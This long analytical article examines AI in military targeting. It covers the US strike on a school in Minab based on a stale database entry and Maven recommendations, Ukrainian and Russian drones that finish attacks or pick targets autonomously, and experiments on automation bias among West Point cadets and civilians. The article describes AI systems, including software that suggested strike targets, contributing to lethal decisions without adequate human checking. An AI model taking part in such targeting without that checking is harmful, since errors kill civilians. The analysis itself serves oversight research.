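| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the other buildings | No correction |
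| February 2026 | School open on the morning of the strike | Site goes on the first day's target list |

The 2019 note came closest to preventing the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an account of a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst's tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

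Senator Tim Kaine describes the note differently. In his July letter to the defence secretary, he asks why the school stayed on the list after US intelligence "warned that it should be removed", and why the military ignored the analyst's concerns (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). In The Decoder's account, the information never reached commanders. The difference matters because linking two databases would prevent a note from getting lost but would do little about a warning that someone had read and dismissed.

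The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. The error did not surprise current and former officials, according to the newspaper's report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data had been ten or twenty years old.

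Accounts of how old the Minab information was range from seven years to more than ten. Its age helps determine what went wrong. An image from 2019 would already have shown a walled-off building with a playground, so the mistake would have been failing to look closely or trusting the label. An image from before 2015 would have shown a single compound, and even a careful analyst would have found no reason in it to object.

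### The warnings and the missing check

CNN reported in July, according to Common Dreams, that senior commanders had been warned in messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". CNN attributed this to three sources, two of whom said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay supplying targets at the start of the war.

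According to Xinhua's Chinese summary of CNN's report, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), both MIDB and MARS carried notices that staff must update information on Iranian targets before using it. Under pressure from the Pentagon's leaders to produce targets quickly, analysts first updated "high-level" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, that could threaten US forces directly. Many lower-level targets, including the site in Minab, still had old data on the first day. A satellite image from December 2025 showed many people playing in the schoolyard.

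Striking the launchers first was sensible because they can move and fire. Attacking the other targets before anyone had checked them is harder to justify. A low-tier naval building would probably still have been there a week later, so commanders could have delayed the strike with little military disadvantage until someone had looked at a recent image. If they wanted to hit the base before its staff left, that would be a reason to check it sooner.

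The warnings, as described, also applied to many records at once. A general notice that data are old gives a commander less reason to stop than a message that a particular building is now a school. If 300 targets carry the same notice and only three are wrong, a commander who ignores it will be right 99% of the time and may learn to treat it as a formality. But at half an hour per target, 20 reviewers could check all 300 in seven and a half hours. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a large staff could have done the work in a day or so.

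It is still unclear whether anyone vetted the target, which is the check intended for this problem. Vetting is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but not whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. The official was speaking of normal practice, however, and CNN's sources describe commanders who departed from it.

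Even a completed review could have missed the school. Albergotti points out that reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. The entry would have looked consistent because all the information in it dated from when it was accurate.

Adding approvals does little to correct an error of this kind. Suppose that three reviewers each catch half of all bad targets. If they use different evidence, one bad target in eight gets past all of them. But if they all rely on the same wrong database entry, they are likely to make the same mistake. Repeated reviews can also make the error harder to find, since a later reader may assume that someone looked at the building on the date of the last review. One reviewer with a current photograph, a map or a list of local schools would help more than another approval.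 Such evidence was easy to get. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

### What Maven recommended

Bloomberg's September investigation cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, they said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Work on the list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some people at Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much.

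The headline on Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, overstates the findings reported below it. Bloomberg's sources also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and no public account contradicts him.

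Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not do so for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, users were relying on a check that Palantir had never undertaken to provide, which is a form of automation bias by omission. A better-informed user would have known that the lack of a flag meant nobody had checked how old the target's intelligence was.

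CNN's account complicates this, because it describes alerts inside the military's target-development platform. It is unclear whether people using Maven could see those alerts. If they couldn't, a design fault left staff looking at an entry with no warning. If the alerts were visible, users got roughly the warning they had expected, and the decision to go ahead explains more of what happened than overconfidence in Maven does.

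The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame. According to the Times, Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder reported that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Times account is more cautious and cites officials. Neither report establishes that Claude had anything to do with the Minab entry.

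### Fewer people to look for civilians

Until 2025, the Pentagon had a programme that could have assigned someone to look for a school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes a strategy launched in 2022 to map civilians' locations in real time and analyse the risks to them before an attack. Crootof puts its staff at about 166 people across the department. The strategy grew partly out of research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

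Under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon ended the programme and, according to Bloomberg, cut the staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The team's role matters because a larger team would not have helped if planners did not show it the list.

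Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist and one of the programme's senior advisers, spoke of the what-ifs that Minab had left him with. People who built a programme may overrate it, and this one was still approaching full implementation when the administration stopped it. Human Rights Watch (2026) makes the narrower claim that using outdated information at Minab would suggest a breakdown in safeguards that US forces had come to rely on in recent years. It lists these as several intelligence sources, teams that advised about the civilian surroundings, and confirmation that each target was lawful.

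A rough calculation shows what the missing staff could have done. If ten people had each worked two 12-hour shifts before the war, they would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, enough to open a recent satellite image and search a map for schools and hospitals. One person working the same hours would have had 86 seconds per target. Both figures assume no earlier checks, but a standing team could have begun checking Iranian sites months before.

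### The same records without AI

Albergotti's sources blame people who missed changes in satellite images or failed to put public information into the database. Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. Officials cited by Bloomberg also blame over-reliance on Maven, and ProPublica's sources point to the loss of civilian protection. One way to distinguish these explanations is to compare what each predicts would have happened if the military had used equally wrong records without AI.

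| Explanation | Main evidence | Prediction without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People and databases failed | The unlinked 2019 note, reviews that changed nothing, warnings that commanders passed over | The site stays on the list and the strike probably goes ahead |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry, cited by Bloomberg | People spend longer on fewer targets, so someone may notice or the strike may come later |
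| The Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff | The team fell from ten to one, and no specialist reviewed the site | With one specialist the strike probably goes ahead; with ten who see the list, someone may well stop it |

Earlier cases give some support to the prediction in the top row. Crootof attributes two US strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, to people interpreting ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. Neither strike closely matches Minab, where the file seemed clear but was out of date. The old Syrian target data are a closer match, because they show that the records had the same weakness before Maven was used in targeting.

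AI could still have mattered by increasing the number of targets. If CSIS is right about Maven's tenfold gain, planners without it would have managed only about 100 targets that day and might have left out a low-tier building in Minab. But President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so the base might have been among the 100 anyway. Planners might also have compiled a long list by hand over several weeks.

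The school was closing that morning because the war had started, so the same missiles a day later would probably have hit an empty building. Most of the children would then have lived, although the record would still have been wrong and the decision no better controlled. The speed of the opening attack therefore contributed to the deaths, even if slower reviewers would also have missed the error.

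A commentary published by RUSI blames speed more directly, arguing that human deliberation had shrunk "to the vanishing point". That fits Bloomberg's report of hours becoming minutes, but it goes beyond the public evidence about this target. The target may have been on the list for years, and if normal practice held, reviewers had at least 24 hours to check it.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since software can compare images and search public listings faster than people can. He may be right about software assigned to those tasks, but he could not establish whether anyone requested an image comparison for Minab. According to Bloomberg, staff did use AI to assemble the list. Assembling it faster, without a corresponding check of the records, made it easier to pass an old error to the people approving strikes.

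The outdated record is the best-supported cause, because CNN, Bloomberg and the New York Times all report it from their own sources. The staff cuts are also well established, though their effect on this strike depends on whether the team would have seen the target. The claim that overconfidence in Maven changed the outcome is plausible but has the least evidence. Officials under investigation have a reason to blame the software, Palantir has a reason to deny that it was at fault, and nobody has published what staff saw on their screens.

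### What the Pentagon has not released

A US official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site. Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran was responsible. By 12 March, a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation would include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

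A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April. In May, Central Command's Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

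By early July, commanders had also not ordered the third stage of the military's standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said analysts had completed the first two stages within a week, and that these indicated the US had hit the school. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. One of Cohen's sources disagreed and said both could have gone ahead together. The same source said senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment had undermined Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

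The delay has practical consequences. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. The public still doesn't know who approved the target, what that person saw, whether anyone vetted the target or how long the review took.

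### Was the strike a war crime?

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to classify the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding does not establish any individual's guilt.

Being next to a base does not make a school a lawful target. A school can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes, and Hegseth alleged in March that Iranian schools were being used to launch attacks. The officials who described the Minab strike to CNN and Bloomberg said the building had been misidentified, and did not claim that fighters were using it.

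Any criminal case would therefore depend largely on what those who approved the strike knew. Crootof writes that nobody is, or should be, criminally liable for a wartime act if no one acted wilfully. She worries that this leaves victims of accidents without a remedy, and wants a system to compensate them. If a commander trusted a record that showed no sign of trouble, the strike would fit her description of an accident. The case is harder if the commander knew that the record needed checking, had time to check it and chose not to. Adil Haque, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, called the decision to proceed on such old intelligence "inexcusable". A court would still have to decide whether taking that risk counts as intent.

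The state's responsibility is separate from individual criminal responsibility, because a military can fail in its duty to take precautions without any one person committing a crime. Two analyses on the legal website Just Security examine the strike under the laws of war. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) treats it as a failure from which the law requires militaries to learn and reform. The first part of *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers whether the available evidence shows a violation. The unpublished report is relevant to both kinds of responsibility, since it should contain the best evidence of what commanders knew and which checks they could have made.

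### More checking by software

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

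Using public information looks most valuable, because it gives reviewers evidence that did not come from the old record. Software that rereads that record can find a contradiction only if the record contains one. Comparing the record with online maps, as some targeting experts have proposed, could have revealed the school even if no one suspected it was there.

The new checks could also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources described. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers working alone catch half, leaving 10. If the software catches 80% of the errors and people still check the rest as carefully, 2 remain. But if the software catches only 40% and people stop looking because they expect it to warn them, 12 remain, two more than before the new checks. Central Command has published no figures on how many outdated targets the new version catches.

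Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a building as a school, a person has to change the official entry. Otherwise the finding will stay in a separate system, as the analyst's note did in 2019, and the next planner who checks the database will see the building listed as a military target.

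## Ukrainian drones that complete an attack alone

A drone pilot in Ukraine usually sees the target on live video but may lose contact with the drone seconds before it hits. Ukraine and Russia therefore both use drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. A pilot still picks the target for most of these drones. A few can select a target themselves within an area a person has chosen, which makes them autonomous weapon systems.

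### Why jamming favours onboard guidance

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. A jammer breaks this link by flooding its frequencies with noise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that cover a much wider area. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, but cables have drawbacks too. The other is to let software on the drone steer the last stretch to the target. By mid-2026, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, Russian jamming had not kept pace with this kind of guidance.

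The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a typical version of this software, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flies the drone by hand most of the way, puts a cursor over an object on the screen and confirms the attack. The software then keeps the object in view and steers the drone towards it. In a test, the pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car and twice took back control just before impact.

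In combat, the pilot may not get that chance. Near the village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a building that a Russian drone team was thought to be using. A pilot called Lipa then tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa and his navigator checked the image against a map, agreed on the building and released the drone. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether anyone was hurt.

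### Deciding earlier

Lipa was in the loop and could have called off the attack until the link failed. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the automatic functions, but the override needs a working link, and armies buy these drones so that attacks can continue when links fail.

The pilot therefore has to make the final decision earlier. By summer 2025, NORDA had extended the distance at which a pilot could hand over control from 400 metres to 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, the top speed the Times gives for small attack drones, a drone covers the shorter distance in about 13 seconds and the longer one in 64. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 18 metres in 13 seconds and 90 metres in 64, enough to come out of a house and reach a parked truck. If the link is lost only because of a small jammer around the target, the pilot can still cancel the attack until the last six to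 ten seconds.

Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and it may be in the air for half a minute or more. Losing the power to cancel is therefore nothing new in war. The weapons differ in what the person has fixed by that point:

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | A point on the ground | Who or what is at that point |
| Drone locked onto a target | A particular object | Where the object goes and who is near it |
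| Drone that searches an area | An area and a type of target | Which object the drone attacks, as well as where it is and who is near it |

If a military truck drives into a schoolyard, a drone locked onto it follows it there, while a shell aimed at the truck's old position hits an empty road. A family car that takes the truck's place on the road would be hit by the shell but not by the drone. A pilot with a working link could call off the drone's attack in the schoolyard, or spare a soldier who raises his hands.

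Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports an argument that future weapons should be required to have AI, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they will hit. The argument is persuasive for a drone that follows an object a person has identified, but weaker for one that searches for its own target, since no person has looked at the object it attacks.

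### How common last-stage guidance is

Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, and pilots have controlled most of them until the end of the attack. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). It probably fell well short, because the Times found in December that drones under full human control were still "far more abundant".

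By then NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules. The founder of another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, told The New York Times that it had provided more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) puts each country's output at several million drones a year, so 80,000 would be only a few per cent of that, but other companies also make such systems.

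In 2026 the technology spread to longer-range drones. A defence source told Janes that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, made by Schmidt's company, against targets in Russia, and that most of the Hornets had AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

It isn't clear whether the Hornet's pilot or its software picks the targets. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that the drone can select a truck or armoured vehicle without a link to the pilot. But the Times reported in 2025 that Schmidt's engineers had not programmed their weapons for full autonomy. Meduza's *NYT* (August 2026) states that both sides had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. The Hornet may have gained the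 ability since 2025, or crews may have it but rarely use it. If they use it routinely, Ukraine has carried out thousands of attacks with autonomous weapons.

Russia has similar drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of a drone that strikes on its own after an operator has set the target.

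### Do the guided drones hit more often?

CSIS's interviews suggest that onboard guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%, counting a hit on any part of a tank or trench as a success. Highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% by hand, according to the same study, so the software helps beginners much more than experts.

The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of over 70% with autonomous guidance. That figure may count only the drones that got close enough to lock on. If 60 of 100 drones got close enough and 70% of those hit, the success rate per launch would be 42%. Units also save Bumblebees for important missions, and Schmidt's team seems to have picked some of Ukraine's best brigades.

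Technicians who work with these weapons told the Times that they tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both this and CSIS's figures can be right, because an expert with a clear signal may be more accurate than the software, but nobody can steer a drone without a signal. None of these figures measures how often a drone hit something other than the object its pilot had selected.

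### Drones that pick their own targets

The earliest claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, 2026), he describes a test two years earlier in which ten drones attacked whatever they found in an area near Bakhmut. He says crews who flew over afterwards saw that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The account rests on his word, and Kyiv has not confirmed it (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

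The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall. The drones in the attack had no antennas, and the group that included this one sent no radio signals. Ukrainian investigators also read code that showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. They had a stake in the finding, but reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and the manufacturer confirmed what the computers were. Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

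People had still sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. Air-defence officials said Russia had been aiming at the station's pumps and tanks, so the software may have worked roughly as intended until the crash. Better recognition would not have protected the victims from the decision to attack there.

Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports similar attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. She says some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. Fedorov said that Ukraine was testing self-targeting drones in Crimea. By August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

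### Why some developers keep the pilot

One Bumblebee test pilot told the Times that "we need to leave the final judgment to the human being". Others give a more practical reason for keeping a human in control. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces says that software trained on footage of Russian tanks in fields still misses many that people can see. A programmer called Jack says nobody has yet solved the problems of reliability and identification. After a Ukrainian drone attack on its air bases, Russia repainted aircraft and put tyres on top of them to make them look less like the images in a drone's memory.

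The usual division of labour avoids part of this problem, because a pilot who recognises a repainted aircraft can select it, and the software then only has to follow it.

CSIS is more optimistic. It says AI can spot decoys and camouflage that fool people, though it also lists both among the most pressing problems for recognition software. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and will soon match the best pilots. But a certainty score isn't a test result, and Hipp is describing his own product. The officer described battlefield tests, though he gave no error rates either.

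A drone that fails to recognize a tank may be wasted, but one that mistakes something else for a target can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. Even software that recognized trucks perfectly could not detect whether a truck carried shells or bread. The pilot may not know either, but can ask the people who found the truck.

### Why others expect the pilot to go

Onboard targeting would let one operator direct several attacks at once and from farther away, which matters because Ukraine is short of soldiers and Russia hunts its drone pilots. CSIS describes a plan by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law in which the pilot only launches the drone and marks a point on a map. The drone then flies, bombs and returns in radio silence. In spring 2026, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard (call sign Walrus) told Euromaidan Press that both sides could already build fully autonomous weapons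 but rarely used them. He expected this to change within 18 months.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. X-Drone's quadcopters can select Russian soldiers to attack, and a pilot can abort. The company's founder told the Times that the drones could hunt alone if the link to the pilot failed. The Times could not establish whether this was happening. Compliance with the ministry's rule therefore depends on what the software does when the link fails before anyone has approved a target.

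Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human-in-the-loop control is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. This does not describe a pilot like Lipa well, since he found the building with his navigator and chose it himself. The criticism is more apt when a Bumblebee puts green squares around possible targets, often before the pilot has seen them, because the pilot is then partly judging the software's suggestions.

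### When the tracker switches target

A lock doesn't guarantee that the drone will hit the object the pilot intended. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system also has a memory of objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he marks a point near a car from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts its aim to the car. This corrects small aiming errors, but if two cars are close together, the software could lock onto the wrong one.

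The software may not distinguish friend from enemy either. During NORDA's test, the pilot turned the drone towards his own van, and the screen briefly offered a lock on him. The test was also easier than combat, with a single slow car in daylight and no trees or power lines in the way.

Pilots therefore need to know whether the software is following a particular object, a patch of the image or anything that looks similar. They also need to know whether it breaks off, flies on to the target's last position or looks for another match if smoke or a tree hides the target. Jack says that recognition becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels wide. A pilot who locks on from two kilometres away starts with a poorer image, and the longer flight leaves more time for something to go wrong.

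CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use these systems in 30 minutes to a day. That may be enough time to learn how to lock on, but probably not to learn when a lock will fail. Hawley's warning about Patriot, that supervising automation takes more training than working by hand, also applies here. Supervision is harder with these drones because the pilot loses the video along with the link and can't see if the tracker switches targets, while a Patriot crew could watch its screens until the end.

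A second drone sometimes films the attack, as at Borysivka. If units compared the object each pilot selected with the one the drone hit, they could work out how often trackers switch targets and under what conditions. Neither army has published such figures.

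## Experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

The armed forces discussed so far have published almost nothing about how often their people catch the software's mistakes. Experimenters can measure this because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Military work on automation bias goes back at least to 2004, when Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, wrote about it in software for redirecting missiles in flight. But Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, point out that most experiments have been small and American, and few have involved military tasks. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. In 2025 they and a colleague gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

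### An aircraft, ten seconds and an adviser

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. In these rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft. The harder pictures hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not be sure of the answer from the picture alone.

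After answering, participants received advice in about eight of every nine rounds and could then keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong.

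Half of the advice conditions gave wrong advice, so the advice was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Because there were only two possible answers, it also contradicted participants about half the time, whether their own judgment was good or bad. Someone who is right in 77% of rounds will be contradicted by wrong advice in 38.5% of rounds and by right advice in 11.5%.

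### Does knowing about AI help?

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, or roughly 46% of the rounds in which the adviser contradicted them. Horowitz and Kahn compared this behaviour with each person's "AI background", a score from 0 to 1 based on quiz questions, exposure to AI in the news, programming experience and use of applications that contain AI. Their model predicts that when the adviser is an AI, people with no background switch 20% of the time. The rate rises to a peak of 25% and then falls to 16% at the top of the scale. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which novices distrust the machine, people with a little knowledge become overconfident and trust it too much, and well-informed people trust it about the right amount.

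The rise in switching has better support than the later fall. The predicted peak is at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more acquaintance with AI went with more switching. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the coefficients in the 2023 paper predict about 19% switching. They predict 16% only for a perfect score of 1, which nobody had.

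Switching also doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, because half of the advice was right. The paper's appendix reports a closer measure of good judgement, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than causing one. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, where 50% is what they would have achieved by choosing at random which advice to take.

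Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for people who got every round right.

### Cadets and civilians

In the West Point study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians from the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI, the rates are 8.3% for cadets (uncertainty range 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%), and the ranges do not overlap.

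Cadets and civilians showed no such difference in algorithm aversion, measured as the rejection of correct AI advice. The rates were 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice may need different remedies.

### What the percentages are percentages of

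The difference between 3.9% and 8.3% comes mainly from their different denominators, not from statistical adjustment. The researchers limited this part of the analysis to the easier rounds with AI advice. Each person had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds, which should produce roughly 1,580 trials for the civilians and 520 for the cadets. The paper's totals are 1,592 and 516, so they seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

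Participants could follow wrong advice in only about half of those rounds. The civilians did so in 143 of about 796 such rounds (18.0%), and the cadets in 20 of about 258 (7.8%). These rates nearly match the model's, so adjusting for age, sex and the other variables changed very little.

Even these rates include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If they were as accurate in the easier test rounds, cadets who started with a right answer abandoned it after bad advice about 10% of the time, and civilians about 35%. This adjustment increases the cadets' advantage from a little over twofold to more than threefold.

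The aversion figures have a more serious problem, because they almost certainly include cadets who had already given the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept it. The paper counts 229 cases in which cadets rejected right advice, but they received right advice in only about 258 rounds. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, though they had just scored 77% on the task. The table estimates how many rejections remain when cases of agreement are excluded.

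| Easier rounds with right AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds (half of the paper's total) | 258 | 796 |
| Counted in the paper as aversion | 229 | 718 |
| First answer already right, at the practice rate | 199 | 414 |
| Real rejections of right advice | 30 | 304 |
| First answers that needed correcting | 59 | 382 |
| Share of needed corrections rejected | 51% | 80% |

On these estimates the cadets were much readier than the civilians to accept a correction, contrary to the study's finding of no difference. But the cadets' 51% is sensitive to how many rounds came with right advice. If chance had given them 247 such rounds instead of 258, it would be 68%, and with 269 it would be 35%. It would also change if time pressure made their first answers worse than in practice. The paper's other figures don't settle the matter because they conflict. Overall switching is 14% for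 cadets and 23% for civilians in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. The researchers could resolve this by publishing the counts for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant.

Until then, the finding that cadets follow wrong advice less often stands and is probably stronger than reported. There is no good support for the finding that they are just as averse to right advice, or for the argument for separate remedies that rests on it.

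Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). Their remaining reluctance looks more like attachment to a first answer than distrust of machines, so "aversion" may also be the wrong word for it.

### Were the civilians biased?

A score of 52% on a choice between two answers is barely better than guessing. It is reasonable for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart to defer to an extensively tested adviser, and the civilians couldn't know that the adviser was wrong half the time. Some of the behavior counted as automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to ignorance. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

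Cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested (8.5%) as for those still in testing (4.6%). This shows that cadets paid attention to the description, and Kahn and colleagues treat it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Whether it would help cadets in service depends on how accurate such descriptions are. In this experiment, the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right.

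A commander worried about wrong targets would learn more from the share of wrong recommendations that get past the reviewer for any reason. Based on the practice scores, about 23% of the wrong advice would have matched a cadet's own mistake, and another 8% would have changed a cadet's right answer to a wrong one. Cadets would therefore have let through about 31% of wrong recommendations, and civilians about 66%. Most of the cadets' failures would have come from their own misjudgment of the aircraft, which a warning about automation bias would not prevent.

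### From the survey to the operations room

The cadets were volunteers in an international relations course who earned a small bonus mark for a survey that took about 12 minutes. They were not serving operators, and no lives depended on their answers. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Three years of using chatbots could have changed how people treat advice from an AI, although Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task requires no technical knowledge. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, and the model does not adjust for this difference.

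The experiment tested only one form of automation bias. It did not test whether people miss threats that the system fails to flag, because participants had to judge every aircraft before receiving advice. Judging first may also have protected them from automation bias by giving them an answer of their own to defend. An analyst who uses Lavender or Maven usually sees the software's proposal first.

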